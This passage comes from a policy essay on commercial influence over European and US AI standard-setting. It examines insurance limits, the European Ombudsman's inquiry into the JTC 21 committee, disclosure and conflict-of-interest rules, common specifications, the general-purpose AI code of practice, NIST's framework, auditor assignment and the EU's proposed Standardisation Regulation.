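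Insurers that do cover a risk may not demand much safety either. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow security demands and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments instead of demanding more transparency.

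The largest AI developers face risks too large for the insurance market to cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for AI risks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also told investors that its insurance might not cover all the harm from a catastrophe, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to do so (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

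A developer with little insurance pays for more of its own accidents, which should make it more careful. But it cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. Contracts also move much of the risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' fees, with exceptions such as copyright claims. If the Lyon company built its software on a model sold under such terms, it could face a discrimination claim many times larger than what it could recover from the developer.

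### What AI companies say they want

Some large developers publicly ask for tougher rules. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. The delay is better evidence of caution because it sets the company back, while the request is only a statement of intent.

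A company might make that request because it fears an accident, a lawsuit or a loss of public trust, or because it already runs the tests and its competitors do not. That same month, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic and four other developers to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The legal pressure is real, but there is no evidence that it has changed a technical standard.

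A developer's support for a stricter standard would be more convincing if the developer backed a specific limit that its own product did not yet meet, or sent engineers to help write one. There is no public record of a large AI company doing either in JTC 21, where the best-documented push by large companies was for ISO/IEC 42001.

Small European AI companies told Kilian and colleagues that standard-setting favours large corporations. One would expect this complaint if large companies were using standards to raise their rivals' costs, but it would also arise if nobody intended any harm. In the example above, tests costing €100,000 take half of the small company's profit, even though the large company would also be better off without them.

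## Which safeguards have been tried, and do they work?

Commercial pressures for strict standards are still weak in AI, so critics want rules that directly limit companies' influence. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for several such rules in a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises JTC 21.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The group had already asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the names of the employers of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the quality and risk management standards. Commission officials replied in August that they held no such documents.

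The European Commission lists what the complaint asked for:

- The Commission should publish the experts' affiliations.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should be able to read minutes and working documents.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests on the committees.

The complaint's model was the set of rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies.

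The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter containing 13 questions, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the judgment about the Dublin youth centre, in which the EU's highest court expected the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

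In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that duty and pointed to the seven officials it had registered as observers, but it resisted the main demands.

Members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argued that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against copying the rule, but not against requiring engineers to disclose their employers.

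The Commission said that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model before the committee's membership and documents could be published. The concern is reasonable for documents, because people could use a free, nearly final draft instead of buying the standard. But publishing a list of members' employers seems unlikely to reduce sales.

The Commission also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the 2024 judgment on free access therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas.

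In April, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her office's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more transparent.

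The Commission does not have to follow the Ombudsman's proposals. The inquiry did not cover CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions and bodies. The decision came six weeks after the Commission cited EN 18286. It concerned the conduct of officials, so it is not evidence about whether companies weakened any clause.

### Naming employers and clients

IEEE already requires much of the disclosure that the campaigners wanted. People who take part in its standards work must name whoever pays for their participation, including a consultant's client. 3GPP's attendance lists include each delegate's company.

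Disclosure lets other members see which experts share an employer, and it makes research like the 3GPP patent studies possible. But large companies kept their advantages in 3GPP even though everyone could see who worked for them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be smaller on a standards committee, because engineers can check one another's claims better than the people in the experiment could check their advisers'.

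Requiring consultants to say openly whom they represent has few drawbacks. Some clients might stop paying them for representation, but the campaigners would probably consider that a success.

### Limiting conflicts without excluding companies

A committee can restrict AI companies' influence without banning them. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts of interest should be a minority on any panel writing guidelines for doctors, and that the chair should have none. If JTC 21 adopted this rule, the engineers could stay, but a chair without conflicts would judge whether the group has reached consensus.

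The medical evidence for such rules is suggestive. A 2020 review by Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues combined four studies covering 86 clinical guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts of interest recommended the drug or device in question about 26% more often, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Finding enough people without conflicts would be harder for AI standards. JTC 21 was already short of experts, and a rule limiting company engineers to a minority could leave groups such as the one drafting the dataset standard with hardly anyone. A rule requiring an independent chair would be easier to meet, since each group needs only one.

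### Public comments and formal objections

The public enquiry on EN 18286 took 12 weeks, while the project took two years from approval to citation. Public review is therefore not the main cause of delay, although dealing with the comments also takes time.

It is less clear that public comments make rules stricter. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Comments from businesses influenced the final rules, but other comments did not, and business influence grew as the share of business comments rose. An enquiry open to everybody may therefore favour organisations with staff to write comments. Federal agencies differ from standards committees, but the problem of who has time to respond is much the same.

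After a standard has been cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Governments have used this successfully. In January 2015, for example, after an objection about diggers whose drivers could not see people nearby, the Commission ruled that the visibility clause of the standard for earth-moving machinery gave no presumption of conformity. But the standard dated from 2006, so machines had been sold under it for years.

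A trade union that thinks a cited AI standard is too weak cannot start this procedure itself. It has to persuade a government or the Parliament to start it.

### Standards written by the Commission

Common specifications shift the drafting from standards bodies to the European Commission. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write them if it has requested harmonised standards and not received usable ones, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline or did not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited in the EU's Official Journal within a reasonable period. It has to consult an advisory forum that includes companies, civil society and the standards bodies, and national governments vote on the text.

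Common specifications would also bind companies more tightly than harmonised standards. A provider that ignores a harmonised standard only has to satisfy the Act's loose text, but one that ignores common specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission set a two-point limit on unequal error rates, the Lyon company could not choose a ten-point limit without justifying it.

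The Commission has not tried this for AI, but the EU has had common specifications for high-risk medical tests since 2002, and they set numerical thresholds. For example, a first-line HIV test for screening blood must give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected donors, in a trial of at least 5,000 donations.

This shows that European authorities can set demanding limits when they write the text, but they may not be able to do so for hiring software, whose errors are much harder to measure.

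*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, also warns that copyright questions remain unresolved, and that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform of standardisation could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the negotiating texts for adding common specifications to several product laws, including those on machinery and batteries.

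Political control could make specifications stricter or weaker. A Commission worried about fundamental rights could write strict ones, but the current Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Companies would lobby its officials instead of joining the committee.

### Independent chairs and a government agency

For general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting of a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on three drafts. The chairs delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. The process took about nine months from the first meeting, which was fast compared with JTC 21's work.

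Companies still had plenty of access. The timetable included separate workshops for model providers to meet the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

The published drafts let outsiders follow how particular requirements changed, which they cannot do for JTC 21. The second draft required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider. Companies that wanted a lighter code had reason to welcome this, but the chairs may also have thought that discrimination belonged elsewhere in a chapter mostly about catastrophic risks. The drafts do not show whose argument led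 to the change.

In the United States, Congress asked for a voluntary framework, and NIST staff wrote the AI Risk Management Framework themselves. They spent 18 months on it, received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, and published it in January 2023.

| Test | Code of practice, safety and security chapter | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The most capable general-purpose models; four named risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, plus others the developer identifies | Any AI system; harm to people, organisations and the environment |
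| Level | The developer sets its own limits on risk; fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents | None |
| Repeatability | Good on deadlines and on whether tests took place, weaker on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Weak, because most of its goals are general |
| Obligation | Firm commitments, but only for companies that sign | Entirely voluntary |
| Checker | The AI Office; outside evaluators must also test the model in many cases | Nobody, unless a law or a customer requires it |

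The code is stricter than NIST's framework on nearly every test. It also requires more outside checking than the draft European standard on risk management does for hiring software. The difference between the code and NIST's framework may have little to do with who wrote them, because the AI Act already placed legal duties on these developers and gave the AI Office power to enforce them, whereas NIST had no such law behind it.

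However, none of the three texts sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. NIST's framework, drafted by government staff, "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The code, drafted by independent chairs, lets developers define their own limits, and prEN 18228, drafted by a committee full of companies, does the same for providers. This is evidence that committee membership alone doesn't explain the missing limit, though companies lobbied or commented on all three texts.

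Stricter drafting also cannot fill the gaps left by a voluntary code. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In February 2026 the Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened a separate inquiry into the code (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). She asked why the Commission had not used an implementing act to give the code general validity across the EU, and she also asked about reporting on energy use. She closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

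Since 2025, NIST has been testing a compromise it calls "zero drafts". Its staff gather suggestions from anyone, write a first draft and hand it to a private standards body to finish. This could reduce the advantage of the company that is first to bring its own policy, but the private committee can still rewrite everything.

Government drafting can have problems even when no company sits on a committee. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. A worse case came in 2006, when NIST included a random-number generator promoted by the National Security Agency in a cryptography standard. Researchers soon warned that it could contain a back door, but NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion.

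### Separating standards from certification

Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, has split its standards work from its commercial testing. A non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, now writes the standards, and a company, UL Solutions, tests and certifies products. In 2024 the non-profit sold shares in UL Solutions to the public but kept control of the company, so the non-profit's finances still depend on how well the certifier does.

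Splitting BSI in the same way would help only if the standards body no longer benefited from certification. It would then need other income, which would bring other pressures. The split also wouldn't stop certifiers' employees from sitting on standards committees.

The EU AI Act tells notified bodies to take part in European standardisation, directly or through representatives, or at least to keep up with the relevant standards. Their participation is useful because their assessors know which clauses nobody can check. One compromise would let them advise on whether a requirement is testable, but not lead the group that decides how often an audit must take place.

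### Choosing and paying the auditor

Independent assignment and payment of auditors have the strongest evidence of any safeguard here, from the Gujarat trial. The state's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. But auditors in the trial received nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the same increase would raise the Lyon company's €12,000 audit to €22,500. The increase might be smaller in Europe if fees there already cover a proper audit.

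Assignment can be difficult to introduce. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain bond issues, so that issuers could no longer shop for a good rating. Congress instead required a study and allowed the financial regulator to create such a system later, which it never did. Critics argue that agencies certain of getting work would have less reason to do it well, which is why Gujarat's re-measurement matters.

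For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the European Commission now assigns the notified body, but the provider still pays it. The provider cannot switch to another body after a bad result, which should weaken the notified body's biggest incentive to be lenient. Nobody knows yet how well this works.

### The EU's reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests, provide for common specifications as a "targeted fallback", and use dedicated repositories to give free access to standards developed under EU law. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The Commission expects the average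 time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Bonini's *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento per risparmi* (2026) reports expected savings of €300 million a year.

The change most relevant to commercial influence is a duty to publish who took part in developing each standard. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation, says standards bodies would have to list every stakeholder involved. That comes close to what Corporate Europe Observatory asked for. The list's value will depend on whether it names a consultant's client or only the consultancy.

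The proposal would also let the Commission request standards from bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to the Greek analysis, this should speed up work and bring in organisations that already write important software standards. It could also bring back the forum shopping that the three bodies' monopoly now prevents, although the Commission, rather than the company, would choose the body. A lot would depend on how the Commission checked a new body's membership and voting rules.

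CEN and CENELEC support faster work but say parts of the proposal could weaken and fragment the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), an Italian news summary. They have a commercial reason to object to new competitors and free access, though fragmentation is a risk if several bodies write overlapping standards. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations representing small firms welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation than the Commission has offered.

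Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. Unless they move unusually fast, JTC 21 will finish many of its standards under the old rules.

### Licensing private verifiers

Some American proposals would keep private checkers but license them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which.

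SB 813, a 2025 California bill, applied a similar idea. The state's attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and could have revoked a licence if an organisation lost its independence from the industry. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers that obtained it would have gained protection from some lawsuits. The bill stalled in the state senate.

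Licensed verifiers could react faster than a legislature and hire specialists whom a government cannot afford. But developers would still choose and pay the verifiers, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The government would have to test the verifiers' work itself, so it would still need some of the expertise it had hoped to hire from outside.

Protecting the developers of certified models from lawsuits makes the problem worse. It makes a certificate more valuable to the developer, which increases the pressure on the verifier to grant one. It also makes it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win damages, and their lawsuits are one way that wrongly granted certificates are discovered.
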